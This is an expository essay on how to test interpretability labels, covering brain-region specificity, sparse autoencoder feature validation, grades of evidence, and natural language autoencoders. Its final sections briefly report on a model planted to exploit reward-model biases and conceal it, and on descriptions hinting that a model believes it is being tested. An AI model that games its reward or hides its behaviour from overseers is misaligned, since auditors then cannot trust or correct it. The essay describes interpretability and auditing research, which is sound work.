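Tissue maps don't help with labels that describe what a region represents. Suppose part of the visual cortex responds strongly to pictures of surfing. It may represent surfing, or it may respond to water, people or a certain pose. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Specificity*, built a system called BrainTRACE to separate these possibilities. For each of 260 visual concepts, it collects three kinds of image:

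- pictures of the concept, such as a person surfing;
- pictures of related things without the concept, such as a beach, a wave or a man fishing;
- edited copies of the first pictures, with the concept removed and the rest left as unchanged as possible.

An encoding model, trained on scans of people looking at photographs, then predicts how each voxel would respond to every image. The specificity score compares a voxel's predicted response to the concept with its predicted responses to the ten related pictures that activate it most and to the most activating edit of each original. A positive score means that the voxel is predicted to respond more to surfing than to these alternatives.

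Golbari and colleagues first chose regions for one volunteer by activation alone, the older method. For 73.4% of the concepts, the region responded strongly but had a negative specificity score, which they counted as a false positive. When they chose voxels by specificity and dropped concepts that failed on the training images, false positives fell to 23% on new images. The share of regions that passed rose from 26.6% to 38.7%.

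These percentages appear to be shares of all 260 concepts, including those that BrainTRACE dropped. Of the regions it reported, about 37% (23 out of 61.7) would still be false positives. We should also expect some improvement because Golbari and colleagues used the same kind of score to choose regions and to judge them, and both scores came from predicted responses.

Real scans provide better support. For the 50 best concepts in four volunteers, BrainTRACE's regions averaged 0.71 on a specificity measure based on recorded responses, compared with 0.27 for the older method's regions. They responded to the concepts about as strongly as the older method's regions did. BrainTRACE also found areas that neuroscientists already knew. Of its top 100 voxels for each category, 99% fell in the expected regions for bodies and words, 90% for faces and 74% for places.

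The remaining false positives often involved broad properties such as sky, reflection or lighting contrast. In many of these cases, pictures meant to exclude sky still contained it. A specificity test, including one for a feature label, is reliable only if its negative examples lack the property being tested.

### Near misses and counterexamples

Testing a feature label is easier in one respect, because the researcher can record the network's response to each new text instead of predicting it. Choosing the texts is difficult because random text seldom includes near misses. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, therefore searched for negative sentences similar to the positive ones. A sentence about 2001 closely resembles one about 2000, so such a search would probably show that "years 2000 and 2001" is the wrong label for the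 "2000" neuron.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi found that the closer negatives exposed biases in existing labelling methods. They also improved the labels by having the language model build each one from separate components and refine it repeatedly.

A language model can also write counterexamples to a label. Ma, Liang and colleagues used one to test supposed reasoning features, with thresholds set in advance. A text without reasoning counted against the label if the feature's activation rose above half its maximum on the original reasoning passages. A reworded reasoning passage counted against it if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. The search ended early if it found three counterexamples of each kind.

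Testing up to 20 features took about two hours on one graphics processor, or roughly six minutes per feature. At that speed, testing a dictionary of 16,384 features would take about 68 days on one processor, or less than a day on a hundred. Running the language model that writes the texts would cost extra. A persistent search will probably find a counterexample to most labels, so how often a label fails on ordinary near misses is more informative than whether a counterexample exists.

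A researcher who tests a whole dictionary also needs protection against chance results. Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, calls current practice "largely correlational and ad hoc" and proposes a test that keeps a running score for each feature. The researcher runs the model with and without the feature, and each comparison updates the score, called an e-value. If the feature has no effect, its e-value averages at most 1. To limit the expected share of false discoveries to α among N features, the researcher may report k features if each has an e-value of at least

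N / (αk).

With 1,000 features and α = 0.1, reporting 50 of them requires e-values of at least 200. The researcher can check the scores at any time and stop without weakening the guarantee. But the test determines only whether a feature is necessary, so a feature can pass with the wrong label.

### Telling a feature from its neighbours

A label can survive all these tests and still fit many other features, as "plural nouns" did. McCann's discrimination score tests whether a label picks out its own feature:

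1. Record the texts on which each feature is active.
2. Find the k features most similar to the one under test. Similarity is the number of texts that activate both features divided by the number that activate at least one. If 60 texts activate both and 120 activate at least one, the similarity is 0.5.
3. For each neighbour, draw m pairs of texts. One text in each pair activates the tested feature but not the neighbour, and the other does the reverse.
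4. Give a language model the label and ask how likely the feature is to be active on each text.
5. Calculate the share of pairs in which the model rates the correct text higher.

Suppose the tested feature is active on plural nouns in algebra, and its neighbour on plural nouns after prepositions. One pair might be "The equations have two solutions" and "She walked past the houses". The label "plural nouns" fits both sentences, so the language model can only guess and will score about 0.5. With the label "plural nouns in algebra", it should choose correctly nearly every time. An ordinary prediction score could be high for both labels.

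Eight neighbours with four pairs each make 32 pairs, and McCann estimates that the discrimination score takes roughly 32 times as much compute as an ordinary detection score. That estimate may be too high, because the 32 pairs contain 64 texts and a detection score also covers many texts, including 20 random inactive passages in EleutherAI's version. If judging a text takes the same compute in both tests, the discrimination score would take at most about three times as much.

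McCann has not yet run the test, and the results may depend on how a researcher chooses the neighbours. An alternative that needs no new test is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share it. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall to 0.009, because 101 features have that label. But anyone could avoid the penalty by rewording the label to "nouns in the plural", which would identify the feature no better.

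With a probability map of the cortex, a researcher whose peak lies near areas 44 and 45 can already see the rival label and how often it applies. Feature databases could likewise list the nearest features that a label also fits.

### What could a researcher say about a "trees" feature?

Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies of sparse autoencoders in October 2026 and graded the evidence as weak, moderate or stronger. They graded each claim separately, so one paper can offer good evidence that a feature responds to something but poor evidence that the model uses the feature.

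A Neuronpedia page labels a feature of Gemma 2 2B "trees". The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the label from the examples that activate the feature most, and the page shows "No Scores". In the table below, the middle column summarizes the survey's criteria, and the last column applies them to this label.

| Claim and grade | Evidence | What a researcher could say |
|---|---|---|
| Description, weak | Selected activating examples | "The strongest examples seem to be about trees." |
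| Description, moderate | Correct predictions on unseen positive and negative examples | "On ordinary text, the feature is usually active on trees and inactive elsewhere." |
| Description, stronger | Near misses, counterexamples and comparison with similar features | "It responds to trees but not to flowers, timber or family trees, and the label fits it better than similar features." |
| Mechanism, weak | A change in behaviour without adequate controls | "The output changed when we altered the feature." |
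| Mechanism, moderate | A targeted change with the predicted effect | "Altering the feature changes what the model writes about trees." |
| Mechanism, stronger | Controlled changes in meaning, controls for reconstruction error and tests of other pathways | "The model normally uses this feature to write about trees." |

The page supports only the first statement, which is enough for someone browsing for features to study but not for someone who wants to detect text about trees. A Brodmann number from the Talairach atlas would not qualify for even the weak grade, because nobody had seen any of the cells it refers to in that brain.

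The survey also grades claims that a feature can predict an outcome or control a task. A feature can be useful for control even when the explanation of how it works is wrong.

An intervention with the predicted effect gets only a moderate grade for mechanism because it may work by a route the model doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example in which the model's activity is three numbers and its output is the sum of the second and third. Input A produces the activity (2, 0, 1) and input B produces (0, 0, 0), so the output is 1 for A and 0 for B because their third numbers differ. If a researcher copies A's activity into B along the direction (1, 1, 0), B's activity becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output becomes 1. The edit produces the predicted output by changing the second number, which was zero for both inputs, and leaves the third unchanged.

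Reconstruction error can mislead in another way. An SAE rebuilds activity imperfectly, so replacing the original activity h with the SAE's version changes the model before the researcher has edited anything. The remedy is to add only the effect of the edit. If z is the original code, z′ the edited one and D the matrix of feature directions, the new activity is

h′ = h + D(z′ − z).

When z′ equals z, this leaves the model exactly as it was.

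### A new description for every activation

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026, do without stored labels. Each time, a language model writes a new description of the network's activity at one point in a text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), Šekrst and Geld describe the two parts, both adapted from the model under study:

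1. The verbalizer receives the list of activations, h, in the place where it would normally receive a word. It writes four or five short fragments of English.
2. The reconstructor reads only those fragments and tries to produce the original list. Its attempt is ĥ.

Training rewards the pair for making ‖h − ĥ‖² small. That goal doesn't require readable English, so the developers first trained the verbalizer on Claude-written summaries of the text that came before each activation, then penalised it for drifting too far from that style. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations at one layer about two thirds of the way through each network.

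Describing a single activation avoids several problems with feature labels. A description can mention several things at once, and it doesn't depend on how an SAE happened to divide up the activity. But one of the simplest tests, checking predictions on new text, becomes harder. The label "plural nouns" predicts what a feature will do on new text, but a description of one activation need not predict anything about the next.

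Šekrst and Geld argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the activation. They imagine a description with two claims: that the state occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstruction, in which case the second could be false or missing without lowering the score. If the second claim does affect the reconstruction, it raises the score when it moves ĥ closer to h, whether or not it is true.

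Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own results partly support this. They removed individual claims about the input text from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, so the score has some connection to truth. But false claims helped reconstruction more when they were on a related subject than when they were unrelated, the trends were noisy, and the rate of invented details stayed flat during training. The experiment didn't cover claims about the model's own reasoning, which are harder to check.

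The descriptions have still led to discoveries. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in the wrong language, and the descriptions suggested that the model was treating an English speaker as Russian. That led the developers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. In another case, a description showed the model planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions of the description back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

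Šekrst and Geld accept these results but point out that the confirmation came from other methods, such as steering and inspecting the training data. Such confirmation is hardest to get for the hidden states that safety researchers most want to find. Suppose the descriptions suggest that a model believes it is being tested. Making the prompts more realistic reduces such descriptions, but this would happen whether the hidden state represented that belief or only tracked artificial formatting.

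Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the method on a model that other researchers had designed to exploit biases in its reward system and hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent that could read the descriptions found the root cause without seeing the training data. Auditors using earlier tools such as SAEs had not managed to do this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check the agent's answer because the behaviour had been planted, whereas nobody knows the right answer in advance for a model in ordinary use.

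The developers advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes, and Anthropic confirms findings by independent methods before fully trusting them. But its public announcement described the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who read only the announcement might treat a description as testimony, or the absence of one as proof of innocence.
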